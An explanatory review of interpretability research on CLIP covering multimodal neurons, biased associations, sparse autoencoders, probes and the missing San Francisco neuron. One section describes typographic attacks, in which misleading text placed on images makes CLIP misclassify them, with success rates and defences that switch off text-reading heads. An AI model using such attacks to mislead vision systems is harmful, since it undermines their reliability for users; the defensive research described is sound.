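Some neurons have a clear main subject and respond more weakly to something else. A neuron for cold, for example, also fires for the Arctic on a map. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "secondarily regional". They recommend checking that a neuron fires for the same region on several maps, and for the names of places there, to guard against accidental responses to part of one map.

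Other neurons help to represent emotions as a second role. To find them, the researchers approximated the match between an image and a caption as

xᵀWt / (|x| |t|)

where x is the list of neuron activations, t is the caption's vector, and W is a matrix of fixed weights. For any caption, Wt gives one weight per neuron, which shows how much that neuron raises or lowers the match. Goh and colleagues calculated these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling curious". A neuron that responds mainly to question marks contributed to "curious", and one for prisons contributed to "persecuted". "Embarrassed" drew partly on a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012.

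The formula is only an approximation, so they also tested its predictions directly. For each emotion in the combinations they published, they took the neuron with the largest weight and raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image. The image's match with the emotion word rose, as predicted. This is evidence that CLIP uses these neurons for emotions, but the test covered only the top neuron for each emotion, and such a high activation on a blank image is unusual.

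In other neurons, no subject is clearly secondary. Goh and colleagues call some of these "conjoined", including the one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors. In both cases, the subjects seem to overlap in spelling.

Goh and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Early in training, the model may have been unable to tell the words apart, and the neuron may have kept both meanings after the model learned the difference. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some images, for example when the letters are very large. Combining them may also be an efficient way to fit more features into the layer. The researchers acknowledge that the overlaps may instead be coincidences. Each subject has a name, a typical appearance and many other attributes, so two unrelated subjects will often have something in common. Counting how often random pairs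 of subjects overlap as closely could settle this, but the researchers did not do so.

### Biased associations

Some of what a short label leaves out is offensive or harmful. Besides the neurons that link the Middle East with terrorism, or immigration with Latin America, OpenAI found one that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compares this to earlier incidents in which photo-tagging systems made the same association.

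Goh and colleagues checked whether one such association went beyond a single neuron. One neuron responds to written words such as "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". They turned words into images of text, recorded the activations across the layer, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Of the words that didn't contain "terror", "Muslims" was the most similar to "terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. Without the subtraction, all pairs of words scored high because every image showed black text on a white background, and "terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98.

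The emotion weights also included troubling links. The word "accepted" drew on an LGBT neuron, "confident" on a neuron for overweight people and "pressured" on one for Asian culture. These weights connect neurons to CLIP's output, so they are better evidence that the model uses biased associations than the images that activate a neuron are. They don't show how often the links change its predictions about real photos.

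### Describing a neuron by its effect

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes neurons in vision transformers by what they add to the output. Each neuron adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed vector, to the residual stream. In CLIP, the part of this that goes straight to the output is nearly constant from image to image. Disabling a neuron and measuring the change in output can understate its effect, because other neurons often compensate.

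Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured the part that reaches the output through later attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information between image patches. CLIP's vision transformers also have a class token, an extra position that belongs to no patch, and its final vector becomes the vector for the whole image. The effect of a neuron on image I is

φ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ(I) · aᵢʰ(I) · (P Wʰ w)

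where the sums run over all later heads h and all positions i. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, and aᵢʰ is the share of the head's attention that the class token gives to that position. The part in brackets is a fixed vector. It starts as the vector w that the neuron adds to the residual stream, passes through the head's weights Wʰ, and ends with CLIP's final projection P. If the neuron has an activation of 2 on a patch that gets 30% of a head's attention, the head adds 0.6 times this fixed vector to the output.

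To see how much these effects matter, the researchers replaced them with their averages for every neuron in layer 9 of a ViT-B/32. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations instead, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute this smaller drop to other parts of the network compensating. They found that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

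Accuracy hardly changed when Gandelsman and colleagues allowed each neuron to push the output in only one direction, although in principle a neuron could push it in a different direction for each image. In layer 9, these single directions accounted for only 48.2% of the variation in the neurons' effects, so the remaining variation was mostly unimportant for classification.

CLIP's image and caption vectors share one space, so a neuron's direction can be described in words. Researchers searched 30,000 common English words for a small set whose vectors add up to roughly the same direction as the neuron's. The top words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its strongest effects were on images of cars and boats. Another neuron had "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". "Snow" would be a reasonable label, but it would leave out the link to Advent. Even four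 words are only a rough summary, since approaching CLIP's original accuracy took 128 descriptions per neuron.

Gandelsman and colleagues then tested whether CLIP confuses categories that share neurons. For a pair of categories, they found words that these neurons link to the wrong category, then used an image generator to make pictures of the right category that also contained the things those words name. CLIP mistook dogs for deer in 22.7 of 100 images on average, compared with 0.3 when the words came from randomly chosen neurons and 3.3 when they were chosen only for resembling the wrong category. For four other pairs of categories, the method fooled CLIP in 5.3 to 8.0 of 100 images. The shared neurons evidently affect some predictions, but CLIP still classified most of the images correctly.

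The method also leaves something out. A neuron can change where later heads direct their attention, and the formula ignores this.

### One neuron, many effects

Goh and colleagues studied ResNets, in which the nonlinear functions between layers make this kind of calculation difficult. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) found a way to do it for the last convolutional layer, the layer the 2021 study examined. Only one attention layer follows it, so the output is an exact sum of contributions from pairs of one neuron and one attention head. In RN50x16, the model they used, each neuron forms 48 such pairs.

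One direction is not enough to represent a neuron in this model. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet is normally 70.7%. It fell to 66.9% when each neuron was represented by one direction and to 70.0% with four, but stayed at 70.7% with one direction for each pair of neuron and attention head. The heads evidently use the same neuron in different ways, so a single label can't fully describe the neuron's effects.

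For example, one neuron responds to butterflies, while its pair with head 21 contributes most to images of clothing with butterflies on it. Bu and Gandelsman used ChatGPT to compare the top images for six other neurons and their pairs, and found several more cases in every neuron. However, describing the pairs in words didn't reveal these narrower subjects. The best word for the butterfly clothing pair was still "butterfly".

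Keeping the most important 20% of pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things, so splitting neurons into pairs doesn't remove all of the ambiguity.

### Which hidden content affects predictions?

Dreyer and colleagues asked the same question about SAE latents. Researchers often estimate a latent's effect with a shortcut called the logit lens. It passes the latent's direction through CLIP's final steps as if nothing else were active, then measures the cosine similarity between the result and a caption's vector. The score is the same for every image, so it doesn't reflect how strongly the latent fires on a particular image or what else is in the image.

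Dreyer and colleagues instead adapted attribution patching, which estimates how much the match between an image and a caption would fall if the latent were zero. If y is the cosine similarity between image and caption, and a is the latent's activation, the estimate is

R = a · ∂y/∂a

This is the activation multiplied by the rate at which the match changes with it. For the last layer, they showed that this is approximately

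R ≈ a · s · (L − y · c)

where L is the logit lens score, c is the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the image's vector, and s is a scaling factor.

Suppose an image matches a caption with y = 0.3, and two latents have the same value of a · s. The first has L = 0.20 and c = 0.6, so the bracket is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. The second has L = 0.15 and c = 0.1, so the bracket is 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12. The first latent ranks higher under the logit lens, but the second contributes six times as much. The first contributes little because the image's vector already points largely in its direction. Adding more of it hardly turns the vector, and cosine similarity depends only on direction.

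To compare the methods, the researchers set the most important latents to zero, one at a time, and measured how quickly the match fell. They also started with every latent at zero and restored the most important ones first. In a ViT-L/14, attribution patching gave the largest fall and the fastest recovery. But the logit lens did better than the other methods when the researchers estimated a latent's average importance from random images instead of images of the right category. The logit lens therefore seems a poor guide to individual predictions, but may be useful when suitable images aren't available.

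The tests also showed that in the two largest models, the most active latent sometimes contributed nothing to the match, or even reduced it. The researchers define a hidden concept as a latent with high relevance to a prediction but low agreement with the expected category names. However, the search that found clip art and watermarks used activation instead of relevance, so CLIP may represent those concepts without using them in its predictions.

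The 232 misleading cases from a ViT-B/16 are better evidence that the model uses what the labels leave out, because the researchers selected them by relevance. They tested several ViT-B/32, B/16, L/14 and H/14 models on these cases, measuring how often each model scores a real image of the category higher than a misleading one (0.5 is chance). Larger models did better but still made mistakes. The comparison may somewhat favour the other models, since the researchers chose many of the images for having misled the ViT-B/16.

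More detailed captions helped with words that have several meanings, raising the score by an average of 0.135. For example, a longer caption can make clear which kind of crane someone means. More detail made no measurable difference for misleading visual associations, such as CLIP's association of an object with its usual background.

Dreyer and colleagues also examined a CLIP model for skin conditions. They trained a simple classifier on its image vectors to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and found that one of the latents most relevant to a "not melanoma" result responded to a red tint. When they made the images redder, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanoma images and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on the others. They then trained another classifier with random changes to the vectors along the red direction, and its accuracy on melanoma fell by only 5.1 percentage points. This is strong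 evidence that the red tint affected the classifier's results, because they tested it by changing the images. But the problem comes partly from the added classifier, which learned to rely on a feature that CLIP supplied.

### When CLIP reads instead of looking

Because multimodal neurons respond to writing, adding text to an image might change what CLIP recognizes. A finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI found that adding text that activates this neuron could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They placed misleading text on 1,000 ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful if CLIP chose the category the text suggested.

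In 2021, the most successful attacks with misleading text worked on 97% of images while changing only about 7% of the pixels. Others that the researchers listed worked on 36 to 62% of images. The researchers had searched for text that was likely to work, so these figures aren't averages across all misleading words. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

The problem persists in newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which such attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

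The 2021 attacks showed that written text changes CLIP's predictions, but not which parts of the network are responsible. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts in five OpenCLIP vision transformers. They first trained simple classifiers on the class token at each layer, some to identify the object in an image and others to identify a word added to it. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time.

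The researchers then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos and measured how much of its attention each attention head gave to that area. In the smallest model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. The highest-scoring head also reacted to some photos without added text, many of which contained watermarks or copyright notices.

Attention to text doesn't prove that a head causes the mistakes, so Hufe and colleagues shifted the class token's attention in the selected heads between the image patches and the class token itself. CLIP became more likely to choose the written word as attention to the patches increased, and more likely to recognize the object as it decreased. This is direct evidence that these heads carry information about written text into CLIP's output.

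To defend a model against misleading text in images, the researchers switched off heads one at a time, starting with those that attend most to text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. They never switched off more than 10.1% of the heads. On ImageNet images with added text, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 percentage points. In the skin cancer model, misleading text had reduced accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off the heads recovered up to 19.

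These experiments concern attention heads in vision transformers, so they don't show whether multimodal neurons, such as the finance neuron, cause the mistakes in ResNets. The defence protects only the class token, but many systems that answer questions about images also use the vectors for individual patches, which can still contain the text.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, addressed this second problem. They found the text-reading heads by drawing random directions in the space of each head's output and checking which patches contributed most to them. A patch's contribution to a direction u is

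A · (V − F)

where A is the patch's share of the head's attention, V is how far its vector points along u, and F is the average of V over all positions, weighted by attention. If a patch with text has A = 0.4 and V = 5, and the average is 1, its contribution is 1.6. A head whose directions repeatedly give high scores to text probably carries information about text. Random directions are more likely to work within one head than in the whole residual stream, because the space has fewer dimensions and contains fewer other features. Switching off the heads' output for every patch also improved the accuracy of several larger vision-language models at answering questions about images with misleading text.

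In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), the same group instead trained a network similar to an SAE that gives each head its own latents. They found the text-reading heads by measuring how much the latents depend on patches with text and, separately, by using clarity, the average similarity between the images that activate a latent. Text-reading latents have low clarity because their images may have nothing in common except similar writing. A latent with low clarity can thus still strongly affect CLIP's predictions.

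The table shows average accuracy for five vision transformers on ordinary ImageNet images and on three sets of images with misleading text.

| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, dependence on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
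| Liu and colleagues, clarity, only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

In the last row, Liu and colleagues suppressed a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on images without text. This kept most of the protection and barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. Always suppressing the heads had lowered the largest model's accuracy on those images by up to 2.9 percentage points, and suppressing them selectively reduced this loss to 0.4.

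## When an expected neuron is missing, is the information missing too?

The best-known missing neuron in CLIP is the one for San Francisco. When researchers at OpenAI ran their own photos through the model, they noticed that it could recognize the city and sometimes even the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one. They also tried attribution, which measures how much each neuron contributes to a result, but San Francisco didn't break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". They concluded that the information was probably somewhere in the activations, "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold" (roughly, a curved surface in the space of possible activations).

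Researchers could reasonably expect a San Francisco neuron, because CLIP has one for New York. The general United States neuron mostly doesn't respond to the names of American cities, and narrower ones, such as the West Coast neuron, fire instead. In a press report, *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, Kahn (2021) overstated what was missing by writing that CLIP also seemed to have no neuron for "city" or "California". OpenAI had said only that San Francisco didn't decompose into such concepts.

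OpenAI called its observation an anecdote and didn't say how many photos CLIP got right. A test by CLIP's developers gives better evidence that it recognizes places in general. For each photo in a standard test set, they found the most similar image among a million with known coordinates, and guessed that the photo came from the same spot. They were within 1 km for 13.9% of the photos and within 25 km, about the size of a city, for 32.9%. One system built specially for the task got 43.0% within 25 km.

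### Where could the information be?

CLIP may compose San Francisco from other neurons. It recognizes far more people than it has neurons for, and it represents most of them with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Mike Pence. "Jealous" is roughly a success neuron plus a grumpiness neuron, and "intimate" is a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness. The researchers removed some neurons from these sums by hand, so the sums look a little tidier than the model really is. Although "California" plus "city" failed, San Francisco could still be a sum of other parts, such as steep streets, fog and trams.

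CLIP may instead represent San Francisco with a broader neuron. It has no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but its neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for her. Some CLIP models have no neuron for the United Kingdom and seem to represent it with their Europe neuron. A West Coast neuron alone could hardly distinguish San Francisco from Los Angeles, though, so other neurons would also have to contribute.

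If CLIP uses superposition, San Francisco would have its own direction, spread over neurons that mostly respond to unrelated things. Or the information may be absent, and CLIP might recognize the Golden Gate Bridge and a few other landmarks without representing the city as a whole. People who try a model on their own photos may also remember its successes better than its failures.

These explanations predict different results:

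| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Composed from other neurons | A few neurons with related subjects are enough to identify the city |
| Folded into a broader neuron | Switching off the broader neuron harms recognition of its other cities too |
| Superposition | Many neurons contribute a little, and most of their subjects have nothing to do with the city |
| Absent | Accuracy falls to chance on photos without landmarks or written names |

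If CLIP can pick the San Francisco caption for an image from a list, a San Francisco direction must exist at the model's output, because the caption's vector is that direction. OpenAI's conjecture is therefore mainly interesting for the earlier layers, where researchers look for neurons.

A caption's direction may also represent something narrower than the place it names. *There Is a Digital Art History* (2023) compared street-view images from across Paris with the caption "a photo of Paris" and found that some matched it much better than others. The parts of Paris that best matched Los Angeles were on the periphery. CLIP's representation of Paris is partly the popular image of the city, so an ordinary street in San Francisco might also match a San Francisco caption poorly.

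### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. To look for San Francisco, they would:

1. Collect photos from the city and from other places, and label them.
2. Run the photos through CLIP and record the activations x in one layer.
3. Fit a weight for each neuron, w, and a constant, b, so that σ(w · x + b) is close to 1 for San Francisco and close to 0 for other places. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.
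4. Test the probe on photos that it has not seen.

Suppose a layer has a West Coast neuron and a steep-street neuron, and the probe learns a weight of 2 for each and a constant of −6. A photo of San Francisco activates both neurons at 2, so the total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, a probability of 0.88. A photo of Los Angeles activates only the first neuron and a photo of Lisbon only the second, so each gets a total of 4 − 6 = −2, a probability of 0.12.

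The probe works, and w is a San Francisco direction. But the probe may have combined the two neurons itself, and the result doesn't show that any later layer of CLIP combines them. To test this, researchers would have to change the activations along w and see whether CLIP's choice of caption changes.

A probe can also fail when the information is there. If photos of San Francisco gave activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and all other photos gave (1, −1) or (−1, 1), no linear probe could separate them, but a slightly more complicated classifier could. OpenAI's phrase "more complex manifold" would cover this kind of case. A probe may also fail because researchers chose the wrong layer or used too few photos.

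Probes find location information in models like CLIP. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes on every layer of several models to predict where photos were taken, and scored them by R², the share of the variation in location that a probe accounts for. For models trained on both images and text, R² reached 0.8 on landmarks and streets, and the larger of these models averaged over 0.4 across all types of image. Models trained on images alone mostly averaged below 0.3. Only the models trained with text did at all well on photos of signs and writing, so some of the location information may come from reading place names.

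Another comparison suggests that matching images to captions can miss information in the image vector. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (2025), a review, describes two versions of a geolocation model built on CLIP. The version that matched images to captions naming a city was right 64.4% of the time, while the version with a linear probe was right 85.9% of the time. Some of the difference may be location information that the captions missed. The probe may also have learned quirks of its training photos, such as the type of camera.

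A probe restricted to a few neurons would be more informative about how the model represents San Francisco. If three neurons with related subjects did nearly as well as the whole layer, composition would be the natural explanation. If accuracy kept rising as hundreds of neurons with unrelated subjects were added, superposition would be more likely.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs labels, so it can only look for something that researchers have already thought of. Researchers can train an SAE without labels and work out what its latents stand for afterwards.

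The SAE first computes the activation of each latent j from the layer's activations x:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + cⱼ)

This step is the encoder, with learned weights eⱼ and a learned constant cⱼ. The decoder then rebuilds the layer's activations by adding up the latents' directions nⱼ and a constant b:

x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ nⱼ + b

Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second, with strength λ, penalizes the use of latents and pushes most of them to zero on any given image. The directions nⱼ all have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the latents' activations tiny and the directions very long. In another common version, top-k, the SAE keeps only the k strongest latents and needs no penalty.

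As an example, imagine a layer with two neurons. Guitars give activations of (1, 0), snow gives (0, 1), and San Francisco gives (0.6, 0.8). The top-activating images would show guitars for one neuron and snow for the other, so nobody would find a San Francisco neuron. An SAE with three latents could learn these three directions, with eⱼ = 5nⱼ, cⱼ = −4 and b = 0. For a photo of San Francisco, the encoder's steps are:

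| Latent | nⱼ · x | 5(nⱼ · x) − 4 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitars | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| San Francisco | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The decoder returns 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly right, so the loss is just the penalty. With λ = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The SAE could also have rebuilt the photo perfectly from 0.6 of the guitar latent and 0.8 of the snow latent, but the penalty would then have been 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. Having a latent just for San Francisco therefore lowers the loss.

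The same arithmetic shows how an SAE can be misleading. Suppose the activations (0.6, 0.8) came from photos of guitarists in the snow, and CLIP represented the guitar and the snow separately. A dedicated latent would still save 0.04 per photo, so the SAE might learn one for the combination. So finding a San Francisco latent would not settle whether CLIP stores the city in superposition or composes it from other neurons.

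An SAE can also miss a feature that exists. A fainter San Francisco photo with activations of (0.3, 0.4) would not activate any of the three latents. An SAE is also less likely to learn rare features. If one photo in 10,000 showed San Francisco, its latent would lower the loss by an average of only 0.000004 per photo, and using that latent for a more common feature would lower the loss more. Researchers have often trained CLIP's SAEs on ImageNet, whose categories are mostly objects rather than places. A second SAE may also learn different latents from the first.

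### The missing curve detectors

Curve detectors are a better test case than San Francisco because researchers can say exactly what a missing one should respond to. InceptionV1 has a well-studied family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Together they cover many angles but leave some gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of the network to look for features at the missing angles.

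Some of the resulting latents closely matched the known curve neurons, which is some evidence that the method works. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at angles that no neuron covered. Gorton plots the gaps but doesn't list the angles.

To check the new detectors, Gorton drew artificial curves at a range of angles and degrees of curvature, then measured how strongly each latent responded. Because the drawings contained nothing else, the response couldn't come from something that tends to accompany curves in photographs. Gorton also used feature visualization and looked at images from ten levels of activation, from just above zero to the maximum.

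The SAEs also split up neurons that people had found hard to interpret. One "double curve" neuron responds to curves at two very different angles. Its three main latents were two ordinary curve detectors and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double latent was an artifact of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the double latent's maximum activation fell and those of the two single detectors rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that an SAE's latents depend on its settings.

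These results are strong evidence that a feature can exist without its own neuron. They don't show that InceptionV1 uses the new detectors, because Gorton did not remove them and measure the effect on later layers. The search was also incomplete. InceptionV1 splits these layers into parallel branches, and Gorton at first trained SAEs on only one branch in each of the later layers, expecting features to stay within a branch. Follow-up experiments showed that many features span several branches, so SAEs trained on one branch can miss features.

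### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

One of the first SAEs for CLIP, from 2024, covered the class token in a late layer of a ViT-L. It had latents for France, Turkey, Italy and the 1950s, among others. Most of its roughly 65,000 latents were of little use because they fired rarely and on seemingly random images. About half of the rest aligned with the output direction of some neuron in that layer more closely than random vectors would. The other half did not, so many interpretable features may have no matching neuron there, although some could come from earlier layers.

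The names of those latents came mainly from their top-activating images, which don't show whether a latent affects the output. The steering test by Joseph and colleagues measures this by forcing latents to a high value. In the deeper layers of their model, 10 to 15% of latents were steerable, meaning that they shifted probability to only a few concepts. The share was similar for what the study calls neurons, but there are only 768 of these, compared with 49,152 latents, so the SAE has roughly 4,900 to 7,400 steerable units instead of about 100. In a sample of 12,000 latents, about 100 shifted all of the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon".

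Joseph and colleagues also steered a quarter of the units in one layer and counted how many words of a 5,000-word vocabulary they could reach. The neurons reached about 50 words and the latents about 550. Even if the remaining neurons had all reached new words at the same rate, the total would have been only about 200. Many concepts without a steerable neuron therefore have a steerable latent. However, the latents reached more words because there were more of them. The researchers tried 64 times as many latents as neurons and reached 11 times as many words.

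The "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream, which have little reason to align with features. They are a weaker baseline than the neurons in CLIP's ResNets, where OpenAI looked for a San Francisco neuron.

Steering shows that CLIP can respond to a direction, but not that it relies on that direction for ordinary images, because the forced activations are far from normal. Switching latents off is a better test of reliance. Joseph and colleagues did this with celebrity portraits in which hair colour misleads CLIP about gender. When they switched off latents for blond hair, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, so these latents evidently mattered for real photos.

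The latents that failed the steering test are harder to interpret. They may have no effect on CLIP's output, they may affect it only in combination with other latents, or the vocabulary may have had no word for them. A San Francisco latent could fail the test for any of these reasons.

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, did not need a vocabulary because he turned the edited vectors back into pictures. The SAE had 163,840 latents, of which about 58,000 fired on at least one of 1.4 million images. For each latent, Daujotas added a large amount of its direction to the vector of a standard image and had an image generator draw the result. A person judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen pictures clearly showed the intended change. This shows that the directions carry meaning that the generator can use, but CLIP itself may not use them in the same way. Similarly,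 *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found that changing latents in CLIP's image encoder changes the answers of LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images.

### Has anyone found San Francisco since?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic search for San Francisco in CLIP, or for any other list of cities that its neurons lack. The closest result concerns attention heads. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, described the output of each head in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 with a set of sentences. For each head, they:

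1. Recorded its output for many images.
2. Measured how far each output pointed towards the vector of each of 3,498 sentences.
3. Picked the sentence for which this varied most from image to image.
4. Removed that sentence's direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, then repeated the process until they had up to 60 sentences.

Several heads specialize in places. The top five sentences for one head named the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. Sentences for other heads named Beijing, Bangkok and Barcelona. One head's response to the Eiffel Tower in a photo was along the direction for "Photo taken in Paris, France". CLIP can represent at least some cities as directions within a head. San Francisco is not among the top five sentences for any head, but this is weak evidence that it's missing. It could be further down a head's list, and the method can't find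 a city that none of the 3,498 sentences mentions.

Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether CLIP uses these heads, using pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, which often mislead CLIP about whether a bird is a waterbird. Replacing the location heads' outputs with their averages raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.7% to 72.9%. The best of five attempts with ten random heads reached 57.7%. The location heads clearly affect CLIP's predictions, but telling land from water is much easier than telling one city from another.

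The only direct attempt to find San Francisco in CLIP seems to be *Golden Gate CLIP*, an informal 2024 experiment listed by Ecosyste.ms. It looked for neurons in a CLIP vision transformer that fired for every image in a set, and raised the activation of one of them. CLIP then predicted "San Francisco", "Bay Area" and "sfo". This suggests the city may be easier to find in a vision transformer than in the ResNets OpenAI studied. But a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge would have the same effect, because CLIP presumably links the bridge with the city.

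Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a different kind of model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that a particular combination of neurons becomes active for both mentions and pictures of the bridge, and that increasing its activity makes Claude's replies focus on the bridge. The feature is a good example of one spread over many neurons, but it concerns a landmark, and Claude's training differs greatly from CLIP's.

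In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on networks that turn coordinates, rather than images, into vectors. The latents they describe cover regions and landscapes, such as the Amazon rainforest and Australian deserts. One network, GeoCLIP, was trained to match coordinates to a CLIP model's image vectors. The SAEs trained on GeoCLIP accounted for only about half to two-thirds of the variation in its vectors, compared with over 90% for the other two networks, so they may have missed much of what GeoCLIP represents.

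Language models do seem to have San Francisco latents. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE latents, lists one in Llama 3.1 8B labelled "mentions of San Francisco and its associated institutions or events". It also lists one in the much smaller GPT-2, but there the evidence is less clear. Other language models generated the labels, and two of them described the GPT-2 latent differently, one as "references to the city of San Francisco" and the other as "proper nouns related to geographical locations".

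## Do different CLIP models grow the same neurons?

Goh and colleagues looked for the same neurons in several CLIP models. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every model. Every model also had an Australia neuron, but some seemed to have none for the United Kingdom. RN50x4 has neurons for three parts of Africa, while in some other models a single neuron seems to cover the whole continent. Researchers have since automated this kind of comparison, but they have mostly applied it to other models or compared CLIP with very different models.

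### Why do some neurons appear in every model?

Goh and colleagues think chance plays a large part in which people and places get a neuron. People seem more likely to have one if they appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions. OpenAI collected its data in 2019, and the researchers suspect data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

Frequency doesn't seem to explain everything for places, since the United Kingdom isn't rare in English captions. The researchers suggest that a neuron is less likely to form reliably when its subject belongs to a natural larger category. A model can group the United Kingdom with the rest of Europe, and East Africa with the rest of Africa. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no obvious larger region to be grouped into.

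This is only an intuition, and the researchers formed it after seeing the examples it explains. A fairer test would use new cases. If the intuition is right, Norway should have its own neuron in fewer models than an equally common country that is harder to group, because Norway belongs to both Scandinavia and Europe. Trump is an awkward case because he belongs to obvious larger categories such as American politicians, though he may be so common in the data that this doesn't matter.

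Size may also explain the difference. The models in the study differed in size as well as in their random starting point, so a larger model may have had room for a United Kingdom neuron when a smaller one did not. Goh and colleagues don't say which models lacked it.

### What can four models show?

The survey found a Trump neuron in all four models it covered, but four is a small sample. If a share p of all such models have the neuron, the chance that four randomly chosen models all have it is p⁴. This is about 5% when p is 0.47, and lower when p is smaller. With 95% confidence, the result therefore supports only the claim that at least about 47% of such models have the neuron. To support the claim that at least 95% have it, researchers would have to find it in 59 models out of 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

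Even the 47% figure is valid only if the researchers chose Trump before looking. If they had checked 20 people, each with a neuron in 47% of models, they could have expected about one of the 20 to have a neuron in all four models by chance. The figure also covers only ResNets that OpenAI trained on its own dataset, so the result is much weaker evidence about an OpenCLIP vision transformer trained on other images.

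### How to match neurons automatically

Nobody can compare tens of thousands of neurons by hand, and people may disagree about whether two neurons deserve the same label. Automatic matching avoids labels altogether:

1. Run the same images through models A and B, and record the activation of every neuron at every image position.
2. If the models divide images into different grids, resample the activations so that the positions line up.
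3. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in A and every neuron in B.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match. Such neurons are mutual nearest neighbours.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For neuron u in model A and neuron v in model B, it is

r(u, v) = (1/N) Σₜ [(uₜ − μᵤ)/σᵤ] · [(vₜ − μᵥ)/σᵥ]

where t runs over all N image positions, uₜ and vₜ are the activations there, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. Suppose u has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four positions, and v has 1, 1, 3 and 7. The means are 1 and 3, and the standard deviations are 1.73 and 2.45. Multiplying the differences from the mean gives 2, 2, 0 and 12, with an average of 4, so the correlation is 4 / (1.73 × 2.45) = 0.94. It doesn't matter that v has larger activations, because the formula divides by the standard deviations.

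In an invented example with three neurons in each model, model A has separate neurons for the United Kingdom and Europe, while model B has a Europe neuron but no United Kingdom neuron.

| | B1: Trump | B2: Europe | B3: guitars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Trump | **0.85** | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2: United Kingdom | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A3: Europe | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.25 |

The two Trump neurons match because their correlation, 0.85, is the highest in both its row and its column. The two Europe neurons match for the same reason. The United Kingdom neuron correlates best with B2, but B2 correlates better with A3, so the United Kingdom neuron has no match. The guitar neuron has no match either.

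The rule sets no minimum correlation. If A3 and B2 did not exist, the United Kingdom neuron and the guitar neuron would be mutual nearest neighbours with a correlation of only 0.20. Every table contains at least one match, because the highest value in the table is also the highest in its row and column.

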